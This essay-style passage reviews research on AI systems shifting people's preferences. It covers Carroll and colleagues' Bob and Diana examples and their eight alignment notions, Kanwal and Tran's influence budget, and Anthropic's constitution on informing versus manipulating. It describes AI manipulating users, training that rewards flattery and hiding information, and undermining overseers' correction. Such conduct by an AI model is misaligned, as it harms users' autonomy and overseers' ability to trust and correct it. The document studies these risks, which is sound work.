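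They add the person's cognitive state, θ, to the usual decision process. This state includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects the person's judgement. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world. R_θ(s, a) is the rating that a person in state θ would give to action a in situation s. An AI influences someone if θ develops differently from how it would have if the AI had done nothing. This definition also counts the doctor's warning as influence, so it does not separate good influence from bad.

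In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. This turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he turns back if the AI stops. Each version of Bob has opinions about what the AI should do at all times, including when he is the other version:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by the original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Rating by Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

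Suppose the AI acts ten times. If each action's score is the rating Bob gives it at that moment, showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, while doing nothing scores 100. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it will therefore convert him to conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compare this notion of alignment with seven others.

| Notion | Whose ratings count | What the AI does to the original Bob | Weakness |
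|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Converts him | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in his starting views |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve on them |
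| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each moment, if his views develop as they would have without the AI | Leaves him alone | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | Bob's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Can favour clickbait that costs his trust later |
| Privileged | Those of one version that designers choose | Depends on the version | Designers must choose correctly |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version's, each compared with inaction | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

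Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human feedback resembles the final-reward notion, because raters judge an answer after reading it. This gives a model an incentive to gain their approval by any available means, including flattery and hiding information.

Their own proposal, unambiguous desirability, allows an AI to follow a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. Among these policies, the AI chooses one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. This would permit a reading lesson that every version of a pupil welcomes. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction, because the original Bob objects to seeing even one conspiracy theory.

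Five of the notions protect Bob, but Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge −100. Once energised, she rates nudges 100, including those she would get when tired. Under the notions that protect Bob, the AI also leaves Diana on the couch. That may be right, since she may not want to be bothered, but many people would judge the two cases differently, which a rule that uses only the ratings and how they change can't do.

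Another case shows that starting preferences are not always a safe standard. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that follows the initial-reward notion pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, and he rates every step −10. The natural-shifts and myopic notions lead to the same result.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either permits unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful. Their examples show that these failures are possible, but not how often they would occur. The real-time calculation assumes that ratings from different versions of a person are on the same scale. If the original Bob could prevent his conversion by changing his rating from −100 to −10,000, the other Bob could respond with 10,000, and the model provides no way to tell which of them is exaggerating. The comparison between Bob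 and Diana does not depend on this assumption and seems the more important result. Something besides the ratings has to distinguish the two cases, such as whether Diana hired the trainer or whether what Bob read was true.

### The case for present preferences, and its limits

One clear advantage of counting present preferences is that people hold them before the AI carries out its plan, so the plan cannot have produced them. If later preferences count, the AI can justify almost any change by pointing to how content people will be afterwards. Counting present preferences prevents this in Bob's case without anyone having to decide which of his opinions are correct.

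Their disadvantage is that a person's current preferences may be bad ones to preserve. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, an AI that follows the initial-reward notion keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest by chance, it draws him back in. Collecting his preferences again later may not help, because the AI will have kept him the way he was and he will probably give the same answers. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the current preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

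An AI can avoid some of this by acting on the person's current preferences and ignoring how they may change. It would keep showing Bob what he asked for until he changed his mind, and then stop. But what it showed him would make him less likely to change his mind.

People also change their minds without being manipulated. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, her earlier request was pointless, but if it refuses, she has to live with a past decision she has tried to take back. Present preferences are therefore a good reason for an AI not to change people without their agreement, but a weaker reason to keep people as they are.

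### Limits that people set on their own change

People have preferences about how their preferences should change, and these might settle some of the hard cases. Diana may want to become someone who exercises, and Bob presumably doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such preferences only indirectly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make them central.

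One proposal is based on the claim that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should regulate this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. It divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a person's identity to lasting values. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, but only through policies that satisfy "meta-preferences", which limit how it may change the person. It must not create too much conflict between the layers, increase factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences, or leave the person regretting the result. The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

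They also propose an influence budget. Let Δ(t) be the distance between a person's expected preferences at time t with the AI and under some baseline. The AI must satisfy

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step,

where B is the total budget and δ limits each step. For example, suppose a transport minister's support for speed cameras is 30 out of 100 and would stay there without an AI adviser. If the adviser's memos raise it by 2 points a month for six months, the distances are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, for a total of 42. With B = 50 and δ = 10, the adviser stays within the total but breaks the monthly limit in the sixth month. A sudden rise of 8 points in the first month that then lasted would satisfy both limits, with a total of 48. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as they have written it, it limits how far the minister's views can move from the baseline.

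The budget also treats a true memo and a misleading one alike if they change the minister's mind equally. The rule against increasing factual error helps prevent outright falsehoods, but it may not prevent an accurate memo that omits the best counterargument, since the minister might gain no new false beliefs from it. The test for regret uses the preferences the person ends up with, so Bob the conspiracy theorist would regret nothing and the other limits would have to protect him.

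Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a minimal intervention may be a suitable baseline in some settings, and that an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor. They accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They criticise unambiguous desirability because it would often recommend inaction. Their own framework avoids this by leaving more to judgement, including how large the budget should be and how to measure the layers.

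Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point, and it has not yet been tested in practice. Letting people set their own limits seems better than inferring everything from their ratings, especially if they do so before they start using a system. But an AI could also influence what people want to become, so a rule that protects those wishes would have to specify which changes to them are legitimate. This problem resembles the regress over idealised overseers, although a limit set in advance at least gives the AI something definite to obey.

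### Informing or manipulating

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable influence mainly by the method Claude uses. Claude may change someone's mind with evidence and argument, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

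These rules cover both users and overseers. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they cannot direct it to manipulate users against the users' interests, for example by creating false urgency. Claude should not deceive or manipulate those it takes instructions from, including Anthropic, or undermine their ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. It can disagree with them, but should do so openly and through legitimate channels.

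This approach can separate Bob from Diana because it uses information that is missing from their ratings. A trainer can tell Diana that it is nudging her because she asked for help with exercise. A system that feeds Bob false stories to keep him watching could hardly tell him so and still keep him watching. The disclosure test also gives a usable answer about the minister's memo, since an adviser that left out the best counterargument would have to be willing to tell the minister.

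The test works less well when the method is unobjectionable. A recommender system that openly shows people what they like can still narrow their tastes, and in the simulation even random recommendations caused some drift. The constitution adds a separate standard for dependence on Claude, which is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse relying on it. This standard is sensible for a familiar case, such as a user who wants working code and not a programming lesson, but it is much less definite for someone whose outlook has changed over years of conversation.

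Claude also has to apply the test to itself. If it sincerely regards a one-sided memo as good editing, it will feel no discomfort and the minister will get no warning. To check this, an overseer would need to know what Claude had considered and left out. The rules must govern what Claude does as well as what it says about itself. Kutasov and colleagues got mixed results from training on documents about the constitution, so such training does not guarantee this.
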